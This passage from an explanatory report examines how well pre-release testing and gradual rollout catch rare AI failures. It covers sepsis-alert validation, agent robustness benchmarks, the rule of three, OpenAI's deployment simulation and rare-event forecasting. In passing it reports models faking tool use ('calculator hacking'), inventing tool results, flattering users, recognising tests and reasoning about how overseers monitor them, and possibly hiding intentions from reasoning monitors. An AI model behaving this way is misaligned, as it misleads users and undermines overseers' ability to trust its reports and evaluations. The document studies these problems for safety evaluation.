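The study's main weakness is that the gold model is a stand-in for human judgement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality, reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the effect depends on the number of comparisons. Developers therefore cannot use their results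 to calculate when to stop optimising based on the size of a dataset.

These experiments link optimisation to failure more directly than the work on shortcuts does, because Gao and colleagues varied the amount of optimisation. The experiments also show that some optimisation helps, and that the safe amount depends on the quality of the proxy.

### A sepsis alarm in hospitals

Epic's tool for predicting sepsis shows how such failures can happen in use. The usual measure of such a tool is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

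Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the university's medical centre. The tool raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis.

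Epic and the Michigan team measured different things, so a change of hospital cannot explain the whole gap. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the start of each from when a doctor intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and left out alerts that came after a doctor had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he considered its definition of sepsis imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

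*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found that the tool's accuracy depended heavily on when it made its predictions. Over 77,582 stays at the same centre, its AUC was 0.87 when every prediction up to discharge was counted, 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 for those made before doctors ordered any related test or treatment. Some of this fall may have come from sparser records, since doctors had placed fewer orders by then. But it suggests that the tool relied heavily on signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis, a shortcut that fails when a warning would be most useful.

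In 2022, Epic released a revised model that used an international consensus definition of sepsis. The company told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that this definition had not existed when it developed the first version. Hospitals could also tune the new model on their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions over 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. The new model did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so most alerts were still false. All four systems had tuned the model first, so the study does not show how well it works without tuning.

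The correction improved the tool but came slowly. Epic had released the original version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers published their evaluation. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

### Language models and agents under changed conditions

Recent studies change one thing about tasks that an AI agent can do and measure how much its score falls. The drop ranges from zero to more than half the original score.

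*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 25 professional tasks from fields such as banking and law, and on 25 tasks that involved operating software. Each change removed something, added something irrelevant or introduced an error in one of four places: the user's request, the written procedures, the information carried over from earlier steps, or the descriptions of the agent's tools. The study applied all 12 kinds of change to every task.

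*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a milder test, in which only the appearance of the agent's working environment changed.

| Study and change | Agent | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, professional tasks | Average of ten models | 70.3% | 55.0% |
| Xu and colleagues, software tasks | Average of ten models | 25.0% | 18.4% |
| *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, cosmetic changes | Claude | 70.2% | 67.5% |
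| | GPT-5 | 57.6% | 56.1% |
| | Kimi | 50.8% | 51.6% |

The averages hide large differences between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score on the unchanged professional tasks, 88 per cent, but fell to 47 per cent after the changes. GPT-5.6-Sol fell only from 85.5 to 80.6 per cent. A developer who chose between them by their scores on the unchanged tasks would have chosen the more brittle model.

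Some of these losses reflect harder tasks. When Xu and colleagues removed a necessary fact from a request, the agent could succeed only by asking for it. Real users do leave things out, so the test is fair, but it measures more than sensitivity to unfamiliar conditions. Other failures look more like brittleness. Xu and colleagues examined 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had completed the original task but failed the altered one, and found that it rarely questioned the altered information. In tests of another model, a false description of a tool caused a loss about four times as large as adding or removing a tool did. The tool still ran without an error message, so the agent had no sign that anything was wrong.

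Near-perfect scores can hide similar weaknesses. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), seven models succeeded in an average of 97.9 per cent of tool-use tasks under normal conditions. Under changed conditions, their overall robustness scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.77. They scored lowest, at 0.46, when the change affected what a tool sent back.

An agent can also fail when nothing has changed. In the computer-use study, GPT-5 succeeded in 57.6 per cent of single attempts under the original conditions, but completed only 45.4 per cent of tasks three times in a row. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over two years and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They say two weaknesses need urgent research. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, and their stated confidence is a poor predictor of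 success. A small trial of an inconsistent agent needs many repetitions, because one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

There is some evidence that more capable models are less brittle. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the scores of the three most capable models fell less than half as much as those of the others on average. But the overall trend was weak, and with only ten models it could be due to chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differ by a single point on the study's capability index, yet on the professional tasks one lost 4 per cent of its score and the other lost 47 per cent. The models also differ in many ways besides size and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of either.

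The speech study gives a more controlled comparison. Copies of the model with a decoder four times as large varied by 2.66 points on unfamiliar speech, compared with 8.57 for copies of the smaller version. But Ginjala and colleagues trained only three copies of the larger version and six of the smaller, and three copies will usually show a narrower spread than six. The copies also varied despite broad earlier training, as they all started from a released model, part of which its developers had trained on roughly 90,000 hours of speech.

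The agent studies show that current agents perform worse when conditions change, but not that optimisation is the cause, because none of them compares a heavily optimised version of a model with a lightly optimised one. An agent with less training might lose a smaller share of its score only because it could do less to begin with.

### Lost competence and misdirected competence

"Brittle" can describe two different failures. A system may lose its competence in new conditions, as the pneumonia classifier did at unfamiliar hospitals, or it may stay competent but pursue the wrong goal. For example, a language model trained too hard against a reward model still writes fluently and earns higher and higher ratings from the reward model, but its answers get worse.

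Shortcuts and underspecification mostly make a system less capable when conditions change, while over-optimising a proxy makes it good at the wrong thing. The distinction isn't always clear. The pneumonia classifier had also learned the wrong thing, how to recognise hospitals, but that skill was no use in a new hospital, so the fault appeared as poor accuracy.

The claim that optimised systems are brittle means that they stop working well when conditions change. It does not describe an agent such as OpenAI's long-running model, which keeps finding ways around obstacles. That persistence would count as robustness if the obstacle were a broken tool, but it is a fault when the obstacle is a restriction.

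Robustness tests can reward the wrong behaviour. The tests by Xu and colleagues check only the final answer or the final state of the software, except where an agent must first ask for missing information. An agent that reached the right result by breaking a rule could therefore pass. Rabanser and colleagues avoid this by separately recording whether an agent broke a rule and how much harm that could do. They keep these results out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent would still have a good average.

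A small release is better at revealing that a system has lost competence than that it is competently doing the wrong thing. Users notice when tasks fail, but in the second case the tasks may appear complete and the users may be pleased, as they were in the small trial of the flattering GPT-4o update. Gao and colleagues could see the true score fall only because they had a second measure that they did not use in training. A developer running a trial needs a similar check, such as reviewers who examine how an agent reached its results and whose verdicts do not affect its reward.

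## How much can testing before release show?

If a failure is rare enough, testing can miss it even though any reviewer would recognise it. A short calculation from the best possible test result, zero failures, shows how rare it must be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its uses. If trials are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean record very unlikely, say less than 5 per cent. The highest value left is the one for which

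(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper limit on the failure rate with 95 per cent confidence, meaning a system with a higher rate would pass all n trials less than one time in 20.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures this would cause in a billion uses |
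|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 3 |

By the same rule, a failure with a rate of 0.003 per cent has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*).

The trials must be independent, resemble real use and all involve the same system. A thousand rewordings of one question provide far less evidence than a thousand independent trials. If a developer finds a fault and retrains the model, the result is a new system, and strictly speaking the count of trials starts again from zero.

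The same arithmetic applies to a small release. If 1,000 people each hold ten conversations a day for a month without a failure, the developer has 300,000 trials and can rule out failure rates above 1 in 100,000. These trials resemble real use more closely than laboratory tests do, but a large automated test could run at least as many.

### How far must a driverless car drive?

The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in the mid-2010s. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death to show that a driverless car is at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

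In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) estimated how far self-driving cars would have to be test-driven to establish their safety before sale. The estimates ranged from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on what the tests had to show. They concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

The larger figures arise because a good car can easily fail the 275-million-mile test. A car 20 per cent safer than human drivers would cause 2.4 deaths over that distance on average, so it would have only a 9 per cent chance of causing none. A developer could instead allow some deaths and compare the total with that of human drivers. But showing a 20 per cent advantage with 95 per cent confidence would then take about 6 billion miles, and even over that distance the car would pass only about half the time.

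Counting more common events makes the task easier. Peter Bishop, a specialist in software reliability, objected on an engineers' mailing list that crashes might matter more than deaths. He took the figures in RAND's *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (2016) to mean that a million miles would be enough to show that a driverless car crashes no more often than a human driver. A fleet of 100 cars could cover that in a year. He added that seat belts and air bags would still keep most crashes from becoming fatal. Crash counts are a good guide to deaths if driverless cars have roughly the same mix of minor and serious crashes as human drivers. A car that avoided most minor crashes but sometimes failed to see a pedestrian could crash less often than a human driver and still kill more people.

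### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter standard. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives one failure in a billion hours as an example of the reliability that extreme risks require. To show this by testing, an engineer would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 34 years.

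This is the central argument of *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli. The calculation treats the software as a black box, assumes that failures occur at random at a steady rate, and uses only the test record as evidence. Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem and rejected both.

A reliability growth model fits a curve to the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers remove faults, then extends the curve into the future. Researchers found that such models cannot remove the need for excessive testing.

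The other is to have separate teams write two versions of a program, so that one can still work if the other fails. If each version fails in 1 of 100,000 uses, and the failures are independent, both will fail together only once in 10 billion uses. But if one in 1,000 of each version's failures comes from a problem that makes both versions fail, they will fail together about once in 100 million uses, 100 times as often. Testing each version 300,000 times would produce about three failures of each, far too few to reveal such an overlap. To confirm independence, the engineer would have to test the pair for about as long as a single program of the same reliability would need.

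Littlewood and Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what a tester should believe after a long run without failure. If she starts with no opinion about the failure rate, treating all values as equally plausible, the chance that a program which has run for t₀ hours will survive another t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is only an even chance that it will survive the next 1,000. A tester who starts out confident in the program will reach a more favourable answer, but to conclude that it is extremely reliable, she must already believe nearly all of that for reasons other than the tests.

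Neither argument shows that highly reliable software is impossible to build. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that software met its specification, even though the industry relies mostly on code reviews, automated code analysis and ordinary tests. They trace the accidents that did happen to errors in the specification itself, which more tests against that specification would not have caught. In the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the design did not deal properly with a fault in a single sensor.

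Engineers can also gather evidence without counting trials. A proof that a program lacks a certain defect covers every input, provided its assumptions hold. Engineers can add a simple guard to check a complicated component's output, and study the guard thoroughly. When the required reliability is less extreme, testing can sometimes be enough. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

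There is much less of this other evidence for a large AI model, because nobody understands in detail how it produces its answers. Bloomfield and Rushby say developers therefore rely on random tests, attempts to provoke failures and robustness checks, which give "very low confidence". Most chatbot errors are not serious enough to require aviation's safety standards. But a model that answers billions of requests will encounter billion-to-one events, and some of them may be serious.

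### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI described deployment simulation, a way to make test conditions more like real use. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations between users and an existing model, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and have the candidate model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. A grading model then counts instances of the known kinds, and the researchers use their frequency as a forecast of the rate after release. Once the model is released, they can repeat the count on real conversations to check the forecast.

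In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered harmful or disallowed content, such as harassment and extremism, and most of the other nine covered deception or evasion, such as inventing a tool's results. The sample came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and excluded business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files.

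The researchers compared the method with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These tests cover only disallowed content. Across three releases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases and the existing tests in 7. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing tests in 16.

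Extremism accounts for much of the gap. The older tests scored every model zero for it, so they predicted no change in any of the three releases, although the real rate changed substantially each time. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases with large changes and the older tests in 7. The zeros still show a weakness in the older tests, because the real rate never exceeded 5 in 100,000 replies and a small set of prompts can easily miss something that rare.

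OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecast rates of misbehaviour were typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. Forecast and actual rates were also strongly correlated. However, some kinds of misbehaviour are consistently about 100 times as common as others, so even a crude forecast that gets their order right will correlate well with the actual rates.

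The simulation did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.2. It came closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories, and the planned statistical test showed no sign of an advantage (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change, so she cannot use the simulation only where it works best. But she can sometimes use it to predict an increase, which she could never do by assuming no change.

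The largest error was in predicting what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11 as the prediction would have underestimated the real rate by a factor of only about three.

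Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service rather than to changes in what users asked. When they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the rates still differed from those in real use. They suspect the software they used to generate the replies caused this, and say they have since fixed it. They estimate that with a perfect imitation of the service, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. A forecast for a later model would test that estimate.

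Williams and colleagues registered predictions for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026. In April, before looking at the outcomes, they replaced those predictions because they had improved the simulation. After looking, they corrected two mistakes, one of which had made the older tests appear worse than they were. The corrected results still favour the simulation over those tests, but they say that readers should not treat them as confirmation of their hypothesis. The forecasts for the two earlier releases were entirely retrospective.

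The audit for unlisted misbehaviour has been tested on only one real case. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a retrospective audit of that model's simulated replies detected it. This is encouraging, but the behaviour was fairly common, so the audit may not detect rarer ones as well.

### Models that recognise a test

Replaying real conversations also reduces evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The rule of three assumes that trials resemble use, which is false if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Even a million trials without a failure would then show only how the model behaves when it believes it is being tested.

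Williams and colleagues measured this three ways in GPT-5.2. They gave complete records of its work to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each one came from a test or real use. They also checked its written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Finally, they looked for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how overseers will monitor or judge the model.

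| Source of the records | Labelled as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The detector labelled between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the records in each traditional test as "test". It seemed to rely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Its mistakes on real conversations mostly involved people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

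These figures show that GPT-5.2 can tell tests from real use when asked, but not whether it thinks about the difference while working. On SWE-Bench, the detector recognised every record as a test, but the model never mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning. In tests for scheming, which tempt a model to deceive or sabotage, it mentioned an alignment test in more than a quarter of cases, and a monitoring model often flagged this as influencing its decisions. Evaluation awareness therefore seems most likely to distort tests for deliberate misbehaviour.

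Deployment simulation largely avoids the problem for now. But many of its graders look for deception in the model's written reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may learn to hide their intentions or reason in ways that are harder to read.

### One failure in ten million

Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations. The chance that this failure appears at least once in a simulation of 1 million is

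1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095

So the developer has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it before release. In a billion conversations after release, it will happen about 100 times. She would have to simulate about 30 million conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it beforehand.

Someone must also notice the failure, and one strange reply is easy to overlook. When Williams and colleagues audited 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed they would reliably detect only kinds that appeared at least ten times. They could therefore rule out only new kinds with a rate above about 3 in 100,000. The rule of three, which assumes that a tester notices every failure, would have given a limit almost seven times lower.

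OpenAI says its simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, the company still relies on targeted tests and on people who try to provoke misbehaviour. These methods can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen.

### Forecasting what no test has shown

Researchers have tried to estimate how often rare failures occur without waiting for them to happen. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, start from the fact that a model can give different answers to the same request (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). A model may refuse a request for instructions to make a poison 999 times and comply once. They call the chance that a request succeeds its elicitation probability. By measuring this for each request, they learn something even from requests that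 usually fail.

They then look at how the highest elicitation probability rises with the number of requests. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests succeeds once in 10⁴ attempts, and the most dangerous of 1,000 succeeds once in 10³. The exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes it will fall by another quarter with every tenfold increase in requests, to 2.25 for 10,000 and about 1.7 for 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 requests would then succeed about once in 50 attempts. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in their sample.

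Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from the most dangerous of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72 per cent, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. In most of these experiments, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes less computation than generating many answers and checking each one.

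A factor of ten leaves much uncertainty for a decision about release, but a simpler statistical model did considerably worse. A more serious limit is that the forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in requests, whereas going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue, but checking this would require millions or billions of requests. They also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, though they acknowledge that real attackers adapt.

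A second approach, importance sampling, makes the failure more common on purpose, then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose a modified copy of a model fails in 100 of 1,000 runs, and each of those failures is 100,000 times less likely in the original. The original's estimated failure rate is then 0.1 divided by 100,000, or one in a million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that 1,000 samples of this kind gave estimates of the rate of harmful answers close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples.

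In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjusted a model's parameters to make a chosen event more likely. This let them estimate the probabilities of much rarer events, down to one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after counting the training of the modified model. On GPT-2, 95 per cent of the estimates for the rarest events were typically within a factor of about 16.

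Importance sampling underestimates the probability of failure, sometimes badly, if the modified model never fails in some of the ways the original does. The sample may contain no sign of this error. Yang and colleagues could check their results because they chose events whose true probability they could calculate separately. They used small models, the larger with about 2.6 billion parameters, and estimated each probability for one fixed prompt, whereas a released model receives an enormous variety of prompts.

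A method that varies the prompts needs no access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can use it on commercial systems. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a rare event happens by working through a series of less extreme ones. To estimate how often a model's answers exceed a very high length limit, for example, a tester might find the prompts that give the longest 10 per cent of answers, search near those for the longest 10 per cent again, and repeat. If 5 per cent of answers in the group reached after three such steps exceed the limit, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 1 in 20,000.

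Eshra and colleagues used the method on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations per estimate. But a mathematical procedure generated the prompts by choosing words from another model's vocabulary, so the researchers offer the results as a way to compare models, not as estimates of how often real users will encounter the behaviour.

Except for OpenAI's audit, these methods require the researcher to say in advance which failure she is looking for. The audit finds only fairly common behaviour, so all of the methods can miss a failure that is both rare and unforeseen.

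### Tests that need earlier releases

Deployment simulation takes place before a model is released, but it depends on gradual release. OpenAI could simulate GPT-5.4's deployment because millions of people had already talked to GPT-5.2. The results suggest that conversations from the most recent weeks would make better test material than older ones. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues similarly depend on earlier use, since the researchers suggest that developers build representative test sets from past use or a small trial.

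A developer without such records can use public ones. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and found that 95 per cent of the predicted rates were within a factor of about 11 of the real ones. For misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks, such as lying about a tool's output, the errors were about 37 times as large as in other categories. This is probably because people in WildChat mostly held short conversations with models that could do little except talk.

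Old records similarly become less useful when a developer gives a new model new abilities or permissions, because the records contain no examples of the new actions to replay. Users also ask for different things once they learn that a model can do more. Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

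Agents create a further difficulty because their actions change the world around them. Letting an unreleased agent work on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so the researchers had another model imitate the tools. They started from about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using a coding agent. When the model had access to the original record, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and other aids, a detector did no better than chance at telling real records from simulated ones. But this method too relied on records from an earlier agent that employees had already used for the same kind of work.

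For a system with no close predecessor, the developer has to rely on invented tests, which models can easily recognise as tests, or on a first release small enough that mistakes would do little harm. The developer can then use records from that release to build the next simulation.

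## How does gradual release limit harm, and how fast should it go?

A small first release limits how much damage a fault can do before somebody stops it. How well this works depends on what the developer does after the release.

### The release loop

The developer first lets a limited number of people use the system and monitors the results. When she detects a failure, she pauses the system or rolls it back. She then looks for the cause, corrects it, tests the fix and releases the system again at the same small scale. Once a stage passes without serious trouble, she lets more people use it and repeats the process.

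Suppose a fault causes one failure per million uses, and the developer needs three days to stop it after the first failure. If people use the system 100 million times a day, the first failure occurs after about 15 minutes on average, and about 300 more follow before she stops it. At 1 million uses a day, the first failure takes about a day to occur, and about three more follow. In general,

further failures = failure rate × uses per day × days needed to stop

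A faster response therefore limits harm as effectively as a smaller release. But at 100 million uses a day, the developer would have to stop the system within 43 minutes to keep further failures to three. OpenAI needed about 24 hours just to roll back GPT-4o.

The small stage must also last long enough for the fault to appear. A very small release does little harm, but it takes a long time to reveal a rare fault. At 1 million uses a day, the chance that no failure has occurred is 37 per cent after one day and 5 per cent after three. At 10,000 uses a day, the chance would take 300 days to fall to 5 per cent.

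The later steps of the loop matter because a pause prevents harm only while it lasts. If the developer cannot find the cause, she has to keep the system switched off or accept that the failure will happen again.

### When a small start gains little

Starting small helps most if people notice and report failures soon after they happen, the trial includes the kinds of people the fault affects, and each failure does limited harm.

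If users report only one failure in 50, about 50 failures occur before the first report, whatever the size of the release. The large release then causes about 350 failures in total and the small one about 53. The small release still causes fewer failures, but by a factor of about seven instead of 75. If nobody ever reports a failure, the small release appears to go well, so the developer expands it and the system then fails 100 times a day.

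Gradual release can prevent very little harm if the developer expands before failures become visible. Suppose the harm from each failure takes a year to appear, as it might if a chatbot gave bad advice about a pension. A developer who stays at 1 million uses a day for the whole year allows about 365 failures before the first one is noticed, compared with 36,500 at full scale. If she expands to full scale after a month without complaints, the total is about 33,500, only 8 per cent fewer than if she had started at full scale.

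A trial also misses faults that affect only the people it leaves out. If a fault appears only in conversations with children, a trial among adult employees will never reveal it, and the fault will do as much damage after the expansion as it would have done without a trial. Recruiting a small group of children on purpose, with proper supervision, would reveal the fault more quickly than choosing the first users at random. If children account for 1 per cent of use, a random trial would need about 100 times as many conversations as a trial with only children.

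A small release offers little protection if a single failure could do unlimited harm. In the example, it only delays the first failure from 15 minutes to a day.

### How large the next step can be

Suppose the system runs for ten days at 1 million uses a day without a failure. By the rule of three, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10 million. If she moves to 10 million uses a day, a fault at that limit would cause three failures a day, or nine in the three days she needs to stop it. After ten more days without a failure, she can move to 100 million uses a day, and a fault at the new, lower limit would again cause nine failures before she stopped it. If she had gone straight from 1 million to 100 million uses a day, a fault at the original limit would have caused 90.

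As long as no failures occur, the developer can therefore expand use faster and faster without raising the number of failures it risks. This reasoning assumes that new users resemble earlier ones and that failures are visible at once. It doesn't settle whether nine failures would be acceptable, or whether avoiding the other 81 is worth keeping a useful system from most people for another ten days.

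### Learning by waiting

Economists have studied how to weigh the benefits lost by waiting against the value of learning more. Their answers differ largely because they make different assumptions about where the information comes from.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about a technology's harms as time passes, however little people use it ("learning by waiting"). In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, it causes damage in every sector that uses it, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. The damage grows with the technology's capability. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come.

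A sector should switch when

current gain > μ × λ × η × loss if it cannot switch back

Here μ is the chance that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the gain from the new technology grows, so more sectors should switch, starting with those where the damage would be smallest. The best path of adoption is gradual and typically accelerates.

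An earlier working paper with the same title, Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), gives a numerical example. It puts the chance that the technology is disastrous at 20 per cent and the average time until the disaster at 20 years. Half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8 per cent.

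If the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent, full adoption takes about 40 years. The formula gives no adoption for about the first 18 years. Half of the sectors have switched by about year 35, and the rest follow within roughly eight years. Part of the initial delay comes from the assumption that both technologies start equally good, so the first sectors to switch would gain almost nothing.

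If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Society takes longer to adopt the better technology because the damage it could do also grows faster, and because a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefit lies far in the future. This result depends on the assumption that damage grows in step with capability and, after a disaster, exceeds the benefit.

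Firms would switch sooner than they should, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also switch in the wrong order, since AI that spreads disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax for each sector could correct both problems. If governments cannot set taxes that precisely, they could still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

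The main weakness of this model is its assumption that society learns just as quickly when nobody uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption for simplicity and defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. The assumption suits a danger that researchers can study in a laboratory, but not a fault that appears once in a million real uses.

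### Learning by doing

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes learning by doing, where people discover a technology's harms by using it at larger scale. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of this work, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use.

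Gans's model has two periods. Suppose using a technology at full scale brings a benefit of 100 in each period, but there is a 20 per cent chance that it is harmful and also does damage of 550 in each period. A smaller release reduces the benefit and the damage in proportion. At full scale, the average damage is 0.2 × 550 = 110 per period, which exceeds the benefit by 10, so full use is worthwhile only if people learn something from it.

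Suppose first that people can learn whether a technology is harmful only by using it, and that the chance of discovering the harm equals the share of users who receive it. Full release loses 10 on average in the first period but reveals for certain whether the technology is harmful. If people can then stop using a harmful technology, the second period has an 80 per cent chance of bringing 100 and otherwise brings nothing, so it is worth 80 on average and the total is 70. Releasing to half of the users would bring a total of only 30, because a harmful technology would go undetected half of the time.

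If people cannot stop using the technology, full release gives an average total of −20. The best choice is to release it to 44 per cent of users, which gives an average total of about 8. This provides some information and leaves fewer people stuck with the technology if it is harmful.

Now suppose that one period of waiting reveals any harm, even if nobody uses the technology. Waiting is then worth 80 and beats full release, whether or not use is reversible. A third possibility is that a trial with 1 per cent of users is enough to reveal the harm. The trial does very little harm, so it is worth almost as much as waiting.

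| Source of information | Best choice if use is reversible | Best choice if it is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Use, in proportion to its scale | Full release: 70 | Release to 44% of users: 8 |
| Waiting one period | Wait: 80 | Wait: 80 |
| A trial with 1% of users | Trial first: 79.9 | Trial first: 79.0 |

These results ignore discounting, which would slightly reduce the value of the second period.

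In the reversible case, the prospect of learning by doing can justify full release even to people who expect the technology to do more harm than good at first. With these payoffs, full release is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 31 per cent, compared with 18 per cent without learning.

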